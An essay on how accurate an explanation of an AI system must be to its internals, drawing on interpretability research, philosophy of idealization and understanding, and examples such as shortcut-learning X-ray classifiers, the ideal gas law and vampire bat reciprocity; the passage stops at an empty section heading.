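# Must an explanation of an AI system be accurate to its internals, and how far may it be simplified?

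## What it means for an explanation of an AI system to be accurate

An explanation of an AI system is an account of why the system gave a particular answer or how it produces answers in general. Engineers use explanations to find faults, scientists study them for hints about the world, and some laws require them. Most come from two research fields. Explainable AI largely builds simplified accounts of how a system behaves, while mechanistic interpretability tries to work out the computation inside it. Researchers and philosophers disagree about how closely an explanation must match what happens inside the system, and how much a helpful simplification may leave out or misstate.

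Suppose a program examines a chest X-ray and gives a probability of 0.91 that the patient has a lung infection, and a radiologist asks why. One possible answer is that the lower left lung looks cloudy and that cloudiness raises the program's score. She can easily follow this and check it against the image, but it is partly false as an account of the score, because much of the 0.91 came from a small letter in the corner of the film that marks left or right. Another possible answer is a printout of every multiplication and addition between the image and the 0.91. The printout is accurate, but it is millions of lines long, and she would learn nothing from it about the lung or the letter. Must an explanation be true of what happens inside the program, or can a simplified and partly wrong account still help her understand it?

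### What a neural network is

The program in the example would be a neural network, as are most of the systems that people now want explained. A network takes in numbers, called inputs, such as the brightness of each pixel in an X-ray. The inputs pass through a series of layers, each containing many small units. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, which is a number stored for that connection. It then adds up the products and applies a simple fixed function to the total. The result is the unit's activation. For example, with inputs 2 and 3 and weights 0.5 and −1, the total is 1 − 3 = −2. A common function turns negative totals into zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so the activation here is 0. Each layer's activations become the inputs to the next layer, and the last layer's activations are the network's outputs. Different X-rays produce different activations from the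 same weights.

A neural network's weights start out random. A training procedure called gradient descent compares the network's answers on example data with the right ones and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) write that networks are grown, not built. They add that researchers still do not understand the system, even though they know every weight, can compute the output for any input, and can change any number inside and run the network again. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can describe a machine that processes information: the task it carries out and why, the algorithm it uses, and the physical workings that carry out the algorithm. Researchers know essentially everything about a network's workings, but they do not know the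 algorithm it uses.

Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, holds that opaque models block access to their inner workings, partly because chance enters into their training. Chance does affect which weights training produces, but the weights are fixed afterwards, and anyone who has the file can read them. The models' size and the interdependence of their values better explain the difficulty. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) describes internal states with millions of interdependent values, so nobody can say what one value contributes without looking at many others. Páez is still right in practice, because reading all the weights does not tell anyone why a model gave a particular X-ray a score of 0.91.

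### Outputs, inputs and steps

People who call an explanation accurate may mean that it matches the model's outputs, so that someone who has it can predict the model's answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this behavioural faithfulness. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports an experiment on something close to it, in which language models explained their own answers and other models predicted their behaviour with and without the explanations. Every model's explanations improved the predictions, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the best models' explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions made without them.

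Others mean that the explanation names the parts of the input the model relies on, meaning those that would change its answer if altered. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) turns this into a test that anyone can run on a language model. The tester inserts something into the question, then checks whether the decision changes and whether the model's explanation mentions the insertion. The explanation passes if it mentions an insertion that changed the decision, or leaves out one that didn't. By that standard, the answer about the cloudy lung fails if blanking out the letter would have reversed the verdict.

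The most demanding sense of accuracy concerns the model's internal steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it explanatory faithfulness and define it layer by layer. Following the explanation step by step should give intermediate values $s_i$ at each layer $i$ that are close to the model's activations $x_i$ there, for inputs from some chosen set. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, adopt this definition and stress that the match holds only for the chosen inputs and may be approximate. They also doubt that layers are the right places to compare, since one meaningful step can span several layers.

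Two programs can produce the same outputs through different steps. For example, two programs might each take a whole number $n$ and return the sum of the numbers from 1 to $n$, one by adding the numbers in turn and the other by multiplying $n$ by $n + 1$ and halving the result. For $n = 4$, the adding program's running total goes 1, 3, 6, 10, while the multiplying program computes 5, then 20, then 10. Someone who thinks the multiplying program adds the numbers in turn will predict all of its outputs correctly but be wrong about how it gets them. The mistake starts to matter when somebody changes the program or part of it breaks. If the computer's multiplication fails, the adding program still returns 10 but the multiplying program does not, and someone relying on the wrong explanation would not expect that.

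The two programs agree on every possible input, so they also rely on the same inputs, because reliance is a matter of how the output changes when the input changes. Programs that agree only on a limited set of test cases may still rely on different inputs. For example, if all the infected patients on file came from one hospital, and that hospital had its own style of lettering on its X-rays, a network that classifies by the lungs and one that classifies by the lettering can give the same answer on every X-ray in the archive.

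Two networks can produce the same output but differ internally. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so its outputs over all positions form an image, and the activations of any single unit can be plotted the same way. One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images over many generations by picking the ones they liked. The other had the same layout of units but started from random weights, and the researchers trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull until the two pictures looked identical. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate units correspond to the eyes or the mouth. In the trained network, the symmetry does not seem to appear until the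 output. Varying a single weight in the bred network changes the height of the skull's mouth or makes it wink, while in the trained network it smears the picture.

These are toy networks, and each draws one image. Kumar and colleagues suspect the same disorder inside large language models, but their evidence there is behavioural, such as the older model GPT-3 adding up pencils correctly and chickens wrongly. The pair of skulls is enough to support the narrower claim that equal outputs do not imply equal steps. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) supports it mathematically, showing that in simple two-layer networks the same function can arise from different activations in the middle, and the same activations can serve different functions. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) describes an experiment in which 20 pairs of networks had different training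 histories and then received the same further training. Their average accuracies were about 98.6% and 98.5%, and internal differences remained. This is weaker evidence for the claim, because the paired networks also disagreed on nearly 3% of individual cases, so their outputs differed despite the similar accuracy.

### Faithful and convincing

A person can find an explanation convincing whether or not it matches the model in any of these senses. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, are the usual source for this distinction, though they credit the definitions to earlier work. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. That seems to mean the internal steps, but many tests of faithfulness look only at outputs or at which inputs the model relied on. Jacovi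 and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes that the program reasoned as the explanation describes. A convincing explanation that misdescribes the reasoning may be the worst outcome in that case, because the judge will act on it.

People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful to a model's reasoning just by inspecting it. Anyone who could would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Researchers also cannot judge faithfulness by whether explanations help people make better decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that is supposed to highlight the words behind its answers. Instead, it highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights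 and make better decisions, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

Jacovi and Goldberg also identified assumptions behind the tests that researchers were using. One is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They report this assumption and leave its merits for later discussion, but the two summing programs are a counterexample. The assumption does hold in one direction, since models that use the same reasoning make the same predictions. A test of outputs can therefore show that an account of a model's steps is wrong, but not that it is right.

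They expected critics to eventually find a counterexample to every method, because an explanation approximates the model and so loses information. They therefore proposed assessing how faithful an explanation is for particular tasks and inputs, rather than simply calling it faithful or unfaithful. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) applies their vocabulary to language models' reports about their own states, such as "I'm uncertain", and finds that a change of framing shifts the reports while the task-relevant state stays fixed.

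### Leaving things out and getting them wrong

A simplification can omit details without saying anything false about them, or it can idealize, which means deliberately including something false to make the subject easier to understand or calculate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* has an example of each. A model of the solar system that gives only each planet's position over time omits the planets' other properties. A model of motion on an ice rink that treats the ice as frictionless is an idealization, since real ice has a little friction. A physicist who uses the rink model knows this, which makes it an idealization rather than a mistake. Philosophers distinguish omission from idealization in different ways, and some hold that an omission can be false if it neglects a factor that affects the result.

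In the X-ray case, "cloudiness in the lower left lung raised the score" is true even though it omits the letter, while "cloudiness alone raised the score" is false. But a radiologist who asks why and hears only one cause will probably assume it is the main one, so the true statement can still mislead her. Mittelstadt and colleagues say that anyone given a simplified model of an AI system should know where it holds and where it fails. They compare such models to Newtonian physics, which schoolchildren learn first and which works well for everyday engineering but fails at very large and very small scales.

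The factive requirement is that whatever does the explaining must be true. Its classic statement is in Hempel and Oppenheim's *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), which treats an explanation as an argument. The premises, which they call the *explanans*, state general laws and particular circumstances, and the conclusion describes what happened. Their opening example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The column drops before it rises because the glass warms and expands first, which makes more room inside, and then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands far more than glass. They set four conditions on such an argument. The conclusion must follow from the premises, the premises must include a law that the derivation needs, the premises must be open to test, and the "sentences constituting the explanans must be true."

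Hempel and Oppenheim considered requiring only that the evidence strongly support an explanation's premises, not that the premises be true. Under that rule, an account that fitted all the evidence of its day would have been a correct explanation until contrary evidence appeared. They found it more natural to say that it had never been correct. Páez puts the traditional defence of the truth requirement more bluntly, saying that without it, phlogiston theory and Ptolemy's astronomy would count as genuine explanations.

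The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* points out that, on most theories of explanation, a set of claims can be true and well supported and still explain nothing, like a field guide's description of a bird. The radiologist's printout can be criticized on the same grounds. Later philosophers dispute whether an explanation even needs to be true. Some require truth only of its central claims, and others not even of those.

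### True of the model and true of the world

Cloudy lungs can be a sign of infection, but citing them would be a false explanation of a program that based its score on a letter in the corner of the X-ray. The accurate explanation is that the letter raised the score, even though letters don't make people ill. A hospital deciding whether to rely on the program needs to know about the letter.

Scientists often want to go further and learn about the world from the model. They train a network to predict some phenomenon, explain the network, and read the explanation as a finding about the phenomenon. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this inference fails however good the network and the explanation are. They write the chain as

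$$f \leftarrow h^* \leftarrow g^*$$

where $f$ is the phenomenon, $h^*$ the model that approximates it and $g^*$ the explanation that approximates the model. A check of reliability compares the model's predictions with the phenomenon's outcomes. A check of faithfulness, whether to the inputs relied on or to the internal steps, compares the explanation with the model. Neither check looks at how the phenomenon produces its outcomes, and a claim about mechanism is a claim about exactly that.

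A 2021 study by DeGrave and colleagues examined networks that detected a viral infection in chest X-rays. The networks did well on held-out data, but maps of the regions that drove their answers highlighted left-right markers and image edges as well as lung tissue. The maps correctly showed that the networks relied on the markers. When the researchers swapped the markers between an infected and an uninfected patient's X-rays, the networks' scores shifted much more than when they swapped equally large patches chosen at random. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, and the markers indicated the source. The networks' performance fell by about half at new hospitals.

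Suppose the misleading feature accompanies the disease in every population that anyone can test. Oh and Jin give the example of a patient's posture during imaging. A network that detects posture and one that detects disease then make identical predictions on all available data, so further validation cannot tell them apart. A sick patient positioned as healthy patients are would distinguish the two networks, but by assumption no such patient turns up. Someone has to create the case deliberately, which requires knowing beforehand which features reflect disease and which reflect posture.

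In the last case, the model agrees with the phenomenon on every input and relies on nothing spurious. As with the two summing programs, one such model may produce the phenomenon's outcomes by the same steps as the phenomenon, and another by different steps. Both are perfectly reliable, and both can have perfectly faithful explanations of their steps. A scientist who holds the first explanation believes something true about the world, and one who holds the second believes something false, though both have the same grounds for their beliefs. Oh and Jin conclude that the first scientist's belief is true only by luck and so is not knowledge.

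One reply is to build the phenomenon's known causal structure into the model before training, so that a faithful explanation has to include it. Oh and Jin answer that this structure then comes from the modeller, and that the network may still work in its own way below the level of detail the modeller fixed. They also accept experiments on the phenomenon itself, which could settle the matter, as evidence from outside the chain. Their conclusion does not rule out using a reliable model for prediction, or using explanations as sources of hypotheses, provided that theory or experiment backs them up. In DeGrave's X-rays, the maps flagged lung tissue and markers in the same way, so one had to know where the images came from and what radiologists look for to tell which were related to the disease.

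## The ideal gas law, a false statement that explains

For nearly two centuries physicists have explained the behaviour of gases with a law that is not strictly true of any gas. The ideal gas law relates quantities that anyone can measure on a closed container:

$$PV = nRT$$

$P$ is the pressure of the gas, $V$ its volume, $T$ its temperature above absolute zero, and $n$ its amount in moles, where a mole is about $6 \times 10^{23}$ molecules. $R$ is the same constant for every gas. If the amount and temperature stay fixed, halving the volume doubles the pressure. This part of the law, Boyle's law, dates from the 1660s. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, gives the example of a balloon that changes size with altitude. As the balloon rises, the air outside presses on it less, so the gas inside expands.

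### What the law gets wrong

Physicists can derive the law from an assumption about molecules, and Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, set out the steps. The derivation starts from a sum over all the states the gas could be in, in which a state counts for less the higher its energy $E$:

$$Z = \sum e^{-E/kT}$$

Here $k$ is a constant that converts temperature into energy. Now suppose that the gas consists of $N$ particles that do not interact. Each particle can then be anywhere in the container, wherever the others are. Doubling the volume doubles the places open to each particle, which multiplies $Z$ by 2 once for every particle. So $Z = V^N f(T)^N$, where $f(T)$ depends only on temperature. The pressure is $kT$ times the rate at which the logarithm of $Z$ grows with volume, and since $\ln Z = N \ln V + N \ln f(T)$, that rate is $N/V$:

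$$P = kT\,\frac{d \ln Z}{dV} = \frac{NkT}{V}$$

$Nk$ equals $nR$, so this is the ideal gas law.

The false step is the supposition that the particles do not interact. Real molecules attract each other at short distances and repel each other when they get very close, so each one takes up room that the others cannot enter. The van der Waals equation corrects for both effects. For one mole of gas it reads

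$$P = \frac{RT}{V - b} - \frac{a}{V^2}$$

The constant $b$ represents the volume the molecules take up, which raises the pressure, and $a$ represents the strength of their attraction, which lowers it. For carbon dioxide, $a$ is 3.59 L²·atm/mol² and $b$ is 0.0427 L/mol.

At 300 K, a warm room's temperature, one mole of carbon dioxide in 24.6 litres has a pressure of 1.001 atmospheres by the ideal gas law and 0.997 by the van der Waals equation, so the ideal law is about 0.4% too high. In half a litre, the ideal law gives 49.2 atmospheres and the van der Waals equation gives 53.83 − 14.36, or about 39.5, so the ideal law is about 25% too high. The molecules have roughly a fiftieth of the room, and the attraction between them matters much more.

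| Volume (litres) | Ideal law (atm) | Van der Waals (atm) | Ideal law too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.6 | 1.001 | 0.997 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 2.46 | 2.44 | 1% |
| 2 | 12.3 | 11.7 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 49.2 | 39.5 | 25% |

A simplified account's domain of validity is the range of cases in which it gives nearly the right answers. How much error is acceptable depends on the user. A chemist who can tolerate an error of 1% can use the ideal law for this gas, at this temperature, down to about 10 litres, and one who can tolerate 5% can use it down to a little over 2 litres. The formula $PV = nRT$ doesn't include these limits, so the chemist has to learn them from measurements or from a better equation, such as the van der Waals equation, which is itself only an approximation.

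Mittelstadt and colleagues want users to know a simplified model's limits. Following the philosopher Mary Hesse, they sort the model's properties into those that match the real thing, those that do not, and those not yet known to do either. The ideal gas model correctly describes pressure and volume as inversely related at low density, but wrongly assumes that molecules do not attract each other. A student who has only the formula cannot tell which of these properties match real gases.

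### Which claims must be true

A strict factivist holds that everything in an explanation must be true, as Hempel and Oppenheim required. On that view, the derivation of the ideal gas law from non-interacting particles explains nothing, however good its predictions. Carter and Gordon (2016) point out in *Objectual Understanding, Factivity and Belief* that if strict factivism applied to whole subjects, even an expert with a single false belief about a minor point in a field would not understand the field.

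Strict factivists have a good reply, which is that a physicist can use the gas law without believing it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* credits this reply to the philosopher Duncan Pritchard. A competent physicist accepts the law as an idealization and reasons from it, but does not think any gas has non-interacting molecules. Someone who did think so would understand gases less well. So the physicist's beliefs may all be true, even though one line of the derivation is false.

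Quasi-factivists relax the requirement. Jonathan Kvanvig, the best known of them, holds that a person can understand a subject if all their central beliefs about it are true, even if some peripheral ones are false. Carter and Gordon defend this position and argue that dropping truth altogether would not fit how people talk about understanding. If we learn that someone studied quantum mechanics from sham books full of false information, we stop saying that they understand it. We also don't call a delusion understanding, even if it is perfectly coherent.

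Carter and Gordon leave open what makes a belief central, which matters for the gas law. The assumption that molecules do not interact looks central, because without it $Z$ is not proportional to $V^N$ and the derivation fails. A quasi-factivist has to say that whether a claim is central depends on how the gas works, not on the claim's role in the derivation.

Michael Strevens holds that an explanation has to get the difference-makers right but may distort anything else. A difference-maker is a factor whose change would change the result being explained. In a passage quoted in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, Strevens calls the distorted factors "explanatory irrelevancies". When a physicist sets the attraction between molecules to zero, the literal statement is false, but it vividly conveys the truth that attraction makes no difference to how the gas behaves.

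Attraction between molecules makes no difference to some questions about some gases. Suppose someone compresses the carbon dioxide from 49.2 litres to 24.6 and asks why the pressure roughly doubled. Attraction is irrelevant, and the ideal law gives a good answer. If they instead compress it to half a litre and ask why the gauge reads 39.5 atmospheres and not 49.2, attraction is the main reason, and the ideal law cannot explain the difference. Even at 24.6 litres, attraction lowers the pressure by about 0.6%, which matters to anyone measuring to a tenth of a percent. Under Strevens's rule, whether the same false statement is allowed therefore depends on the question and the precision it calls for.

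### Whether the falsehood itself helps

Strevens's argument shows that a false assumption can be harmless, and Catherine Elgin thinks it can also be useful. In *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* (2022), she uses the term "felicitous falsehoods" for inaccurate representations whose inaccuracy reveals something that accurate ones would hide. She compares models to paint samples, which draw attention to their colour rather than their other properties. In the same way, the gas law displays the relation between pressure, volume and temperature, and leaves out the attraction between molecules.

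Elgin asks why scientists keep the ideal law when they have better ones. The virial equation can be as accurate as anyone likes:

$$\frac{PV}{NkT} = 1 + \frac{B}{V} + \frac{C}{V^2} + \frac{D}{V^3} + \dots$$

$B$ accounts for interactions between pairs of molecules, $C$ for triplets, and so on. Elgin replies that the extra terms can mislead. In conversation, people assume that what they are told is relevant, so a student who sees $B$, $C$ and $D$ will wonder what they are for. Elgin believes that this also applies to thinking, because people grasp the relations between relevant factors better when the irrelevant ones are left out.

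Elgin's other argument is about patterns that many cases share. Near the moment a drop breaks away from a tap, physicists can model the water as a vertical line and ignore gravity. This model shows why different liquids have the same shape at the breaking point. A full calculation would include the nozzle, the changing surface and the particular liquid. Even if someone could do that calculation for every liquid, she says, the mass of detail would hide what the liquids have in common.

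This is a strong argument for leaving things out, but a weaker one for saying false things. "Attraction makes no noticeable difference at this density" is true, though it leaves out all the detail of the virial equation. Elgin replies that many models are simple because they distort, as the vertical line does. Still, one can describe what the line shows in true sentences, for instance that the thread's width is negligible compared with its length.

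In earlier work Elgin went further and defended non-factivism, on which even the central claims may be false. In a passage that Páez quotes, she calls a model "true enough" if it is approximately true, or wrong only in respects that do not matter or in cases that nobody cares about. *Elgin on understanding* (Gordon, 2019) quotes her as holding that an account can give understanding without consisting "exclusively or predominantly of truths", although it must not be indifferent to the facts. The abstract of *Understanding and The Facts* (Elgin, 2007) calls a truth requirement unduly restrictive, since science relies on models that are strictly false. Her examples there include a schoolchild who thinks that humans descended from apes, and Copernicus, who held that the Earth travels round the sun in a circle. The orbit is an ellipse, so a central claim of his theory was false, yet astronomers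 who accepted it understood the planets better than Ptolemy had. A quasi-factivist can answer that Copernicus was nearly right, since the long and short axes of the Earth's orbit are almost equal, as Elgin herself notes elsewhere.

Angela Potochnik reaches a similar view from the complexity of nature and the limits of human minds. She argues that scientists understand causal patterns, which are regularities in how changing one thing changes another. Any real phenomenon contains many such patterns, and scientists idealize away the ones they are not studying. Halving the volume of a thin gas roughly doubles its pressure, whether the gas is helium or carbon dioxide, and that pattern is real even though the usual description of the molecules is false. Elgin objects to the emphasis on human limits. She thinks models, like calculus, are tools that extend what anyone can grasp, rather than crutches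 that a cleverer species would throw away.

Sullivan and Khalifa deny that the falsehood contributes to understanding. They grant that idealizing makes calculations easier and draws attention to what matters, but they count these benefits as convenience. They test an idealization by removing it and seeing whether anything is lost. For carbon dioxide at 300 K, expanding the van der Waals equation gives $B \approx -0.103$ L/mol and $C \approx 0.0018$ L²/mol². At 24.6 litres, $B/V$ is about −0.004 and $C/V^2$ is about 0.000003, so $1 + B/V + C/V^2$ is very close to 1. A physicist can therefore discover that interactions between molecules hardly matter at this volume without ever assuming that they are absent. At half a litre, $B/V$ is about −0.21 and $C/V^2$ is about 0.007, so the sum is about 0.8 and the interactions matter. The accurate equation shows everything we were supposed to learn from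 the false assumption, and also where that assumption stops working.

If the extra terms had been large at 24.6 litres, the assumption would have wrongly implied that the interactions were irrelevant. Sullivan and Khalifa conclude that an idealization is informative only to the extent that it approximates the truth. A critic might reply that nobody would have noticed that interactions are irrelevant without the simple version. Sullivan and Khalifa respond by imagining people who can see that Einstein's IQ has no effect on gases only by believing that gas particles are sentient beings who have banished Einstein. The belief leads these people to a truth, but it would be odd to credit the belief itself with any value for knowledge.

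They also suspect that people confuse understanding a model with understanding the world. A simple model is easy to understand, but so are many crackpot theories. They claim only that the usual examples fail to show that falsehoods can contribute to understanding, not that falsehoods never could, so the burden of proof stays with Elgin and Strevens.

Another calculation with the same gas supports them. Elgin writes that if the results of the ideal law hold up, we have reason to think that forces between molecules play no significant role. For the half-litre of carbon dioxide at 1,000 K, the ideal law gives a pressure of 164.1 atmospheres and the van der Waals equation gives 165.1, a difference of less than 1%. But by the van der Waals equation, the molecules' size adds about 15 atmospheres and their attraction takes away about 14, so two large effects nearly cancel. A physicist who relied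 only on the ideal law's success would wrongly infer that the molecules barely interact, and would need the more accurate equation, or measurements at other temperatures, to find the mistake.

### Models that distort what matters

Quasi-factivists and Strevens both require an explanation to be right about the difference-makers. Some useful models don't meet even this requirement. Martín-Villuendas (2025), in *Scientific Understanding*, discusses "holistically distorted" models, in which nobody can separate the accurate parts from the inaccurate ones. One of his examples is a model of how stem cells turn into specialized cells. It omits interactions between cells, which biologists know are crucial, but still gives researchers useful ideas for experiments.

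Vampire bats provide a simpler example. A bat that has failed to feed may get a meal from a roost-mate, which regurgitates some of the blood it has drunk. It is not obvious why a bat would do this for one that is not a relative. Biologists have often approached the question with a game called the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players meet again and again. At each meeting, a player can help the other, which costs the helper $c$ and gives the other a benefit $b$, or refuse. In a single meeting, refusing always pays better. Now suppose that both players follow a strategy called tit-for-tat, which means helping at the first meeting and afterwards copying what the other did last time. If the chance of another meeting is always $w$, each can expect a total of $(b-c)/(1-w)$. A player who always refuses gets $b$ from a tit-for-tat player once, and then nothing. Tit-for-tat does better against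 its own kind than constant refusal does when

$$wb > c$$

If a meal helps the hungry bat five times as much as giving it up harms the donor, the two need only a better than one-in-five chance of meeting again.

The game's players are in isolated pairs, cannot choose their partners, act at the same time and either help fully or not at all. Real bats live in groups that include relatives, and they give different amounts to different roost-mates. These facts plausibly affect who feeds whom, so the game seems to misrepresent difference-makers as well as background details. If the game still helps biologists understand food sharing, Strevens's rule is too strict.

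Factivists can reply that the game still gets a what-if relation right: if a bat had given less to its roost-mates, it would receive less from them. Martín-Villuendas describes several philosophers who similarly apply the truth requirement to what-if claims rather than to the whole model. Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski hold that a person understands something if they can correctly answer questions about what would happen if things were different. Collin Rice argues that models can give true understanding without accurately representing difference-makers, and *Understanding Realism* explains such understanding as having correct information about what would happen in other circumstances. The model can provide this information even though it and the bats may produce the same pattern for different reasons.

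The evidence on bats gives this reply some support. *Food sharing in vampire bats* (2013) reports data collected under controlled conditions from bats that were equally and highly familiar with each other. Past food sharing and grooming both predicted donations better than genetic kinship did. We would expect this if helping others leads to being helped, although a good predictor is not always a cause. To test for a cause, someone would have to reduce how much a bat gives and see whether it then receives less.

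The distortions have also done some harm. Carter (2014) argues in *The reciprocity controversy* that reciprocity among animals seems rare mainly because the meaning of the word has changed. Good evidence supports the broad original idea, but later researchers defined and tested reciprocity through versions of tit-for-tat. The game may correctly show that helping others brings help in return, yet still mislead a biologist who takes its turn-by-turn copying as a description of what animals do. Its domain of validity therefore depends partly on which questions one asks.

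Requiring truth only about what-if relations also allows large errors about how a system works. Someone who confuses the two summing programs in the introduction will answer every question about changed inputs correctly and still be wrong about the steps. *Explanation, Truth and Structural Realism* deliberately accepts a similar limitation. It defends a what-if account of explanation that requires approximate truth but not correct claims about what the world is ultimately made of. Later science often replaces such claims, and if explanations depended on them, we could not be confident that many of our current explanations explain anything.

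Someone still has to find out which of a model's what-if relations hold in the world. Sullivan and Khalifa make this point with the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Schelling placed two types of agents on a grid and let each one move if fewer than 30% of its neighbours were of its own type. The grid ended up segregated, although no agent preferred segregation. Schelling's agents can move freely and at no cost, whereas explicit laws once kept people apart in Baltimore. Later researchers replaced his fixed preference with survey data about real people and found that preferences do contribute to segregation. If the surveys had shown that all segregation came from racist institutions or prejudice, the model would have given no reason to think that mild preferences were an actual cause. It would still have shown that they could be one, but that claim is true and involves no useful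 falsehood.

### Whether truth and realism can come apart

Traditional factivists believe that understanding requires truth. They also accept a minimal form of realism, the belief that a world independent of our minds makes claims true or false. Potochnik gives up the truth requirement but keeps realism, because causal patterns exist whether or not anyone describes them. Khalifa keeps the truth requirement and takes no side on realism, hoping for a theory that both realists and their opponents can accept.

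Martín-Villuendas argues that neither position is stable. Potochnik needs some way to tell a good representation of a causal pattern from a bad one, and she says that claims about the pattern must be approximately true and that idealizations must not "go too far wrong". He concludes that she relies on the truth requirement she rejects. Khalifa needs truth to measure how close a person is to ideal understanding. If truth were only agreement among beliefs, two communities with coherent but conflicting explanations could both understand the same thing. To rule that out, Khalifa seems to need facts that do not depend on what either community believes.

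The objection to Potochnik works against anyone who claims that truth does not matter, but this may not be quite her view. In *Idealization and Many Aims*, Potochnik says that idealization distances understanding from truth, and that this understanding still gives rise to scientific knowledge. She can therefore allow that "halving the volume roughly doubles the pressure" must be approximately true, while the account of molecules that a physicist uses to reach it need not be. A quasi-factivist could accept this too, so the remaining dispute is largely about whether the account of molecules is part of what is understood. Against Khalifa, the argument shows at most that his theory is incomplete, because one can hold that an explanation must be true without settling what truth is. Martín-Villuendas allows for this by presenting both theories as either inadequate or unfinished.

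### Why one particular thing happened

Many philosophers who tolerate falsehood in a person's understanding of a whole subject are stricter about understanding-why, which means grasping why a particular result occurred. Pritchard imagines believing that vandals burned down his house when faulty wiring caused the fire. He would not understand why the house burned down, however coherent his story was. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most authors think this kind of understanding obviously requires truth.

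Páez doubts that the example generalizes. An engineer might use Newtonian physics to investigate why a bridge collapsed. Newton's theory is strictly false, since relativity and quantum mechanics have replaced it, but it would be absurd to conclude that the engineer cannot understand the collapse. Páez infers that the truth requirement is safe only in simple cases where people can analyse all the relevant causes. It becomes very doubtful once they need models and idealizations, as he thinks they do in machine learning. Oh and Jin treat this doubt as part of Páez's wider view that understanding why something happens is a local form of understanding a whole system.

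But the house and the bridge involve different kinds of error. Pritchard is wrong about what caused the fire, while the engineer may be right about what caused the collapse, say a corroded cable, and wrong only in the theory used to calculate the forces. That error is tiny at the speeds of traffic. For a lorry travelling at 30 metres per second, Newton's formula for momentum is off by about five parts in a thousand trillion. If the engineer blamed an overloaded deck when a corroded cable was at fault, the engineer would not understand why the bridge fell, even with better physics. And a fire investigator who correctly blames the wiring can use a crude model of how heat spreads and still understand the fire.

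So understanding-why seems to require truth about the cause, and the bridge example shows only that it is compatible with small errors in the theory behind it. This favours quasi-factivism over strict factivism and Elgin's view. But truth about the cause is not enough. Páez describes a person who has often heard that greenhouse gases warm the Earth but knows nothing else about the cause. This person cannot say how a huge volcanic eruption would affect temperatures, and Páez denies that they understand why the Earth is warming.

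### A simplification that failed

Sullivan and the philosopher Will Fleisher both apply theories of idealization to AI. Sullivan compares the gas law with a simplification that went wrong. In 2021 the Dutch health institute, RIVM, built a model of how nitrogen pollution spreads. To save computation, the modellers let nitrogen from roads travel only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. The cut-off was later withdrawn because it put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms instead of motorways.

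Both the cut-off and the assumption that molecules don't interact are deliberate falsehoods that make calculations easier. The assumption hardly affects the gas law's answer at low density, but people were using the model with the cut-off to compare roads with farms, and that comparison depended on what the cut-off distorted.

Suppose a motorway and a farm each release 100 units of nitrogen, of which 40 land within 5 km and 60 land further away, so they are equally responsible for the pollution. A model that ignores the motorway's nitrogen beyond 5 km but counts all of the farm's would count 40 units from the motorway and 100 from the farm, and so assign the farm 71% of the responsibility. The same model would give the right answer to someone who only wanted to know how much of the motorway's nitrogen lands within 5 km. A model that cut off both sources at 5 km would count 40 units from each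 and divide the responsibility correctly, but it would be no use for finding the total, because it would miss 60% of the pollution.

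## Teaching evolution to young children

A physicist who uses the ideal gas law knows that it isn't strictly true, but schoolchildren usually believe what their teachers tell them, including the parts that are wrong. This makes the classroom a harder case for anyone who thinks that understanding requires truth. In 2007, Elgin gave the example of a child of seven or eight who believes that humans descended from apes, a belief central to her understanding of human evolution. Elgin writes that a better-informed person would say that humans and the other great apes descended from a common ancestor that was not, strictly speaking, an ape.

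Whether the child's belief is false depends on what "ape" means. Many biologists now use the word for the whole branch of the family tree that includes gorillas, chimpanzees and humans, and in that sense the common ancestor was an ape too. But a child who hears the sentence will probably picture the apes in a zoo, and humans did not descend from those. Education Week (2011) reported on teachers and scientists who wanted to dispel misconceptions about evolution, and gave as its example the idea that humans descended from apes.

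Elgin thinks the child still understands something about evolution. Her belief is better than the belief that humans did not evolve or, in a later version of the example, that they evolved from butterflies. If understanding required true central beliefs, we would have to say she has no understanding of human evolution, and Elgin points out that people do not talk about pupils that way. Her case is common, since science teaching often begins with a rough account and refines it later. Elgin infers that a person can have some understanding of a subject even if a central belief about it is false.

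Two replies that worked for the gas law do not work here. The first was that a physicist can use the law without believing it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy extends this reply to the simple view of human evolution, which it describes as a recognized fiction. The teacher may recognize it as fiction, but the child believes it. The second reply, from Strevens, was that an explanation may distort whatever makes no difference to the result. But the child is trying to explain where humans came from, and her whole answer is that they came from apes, so the distorted part does make a difference.

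### What the child learns from a false sentence

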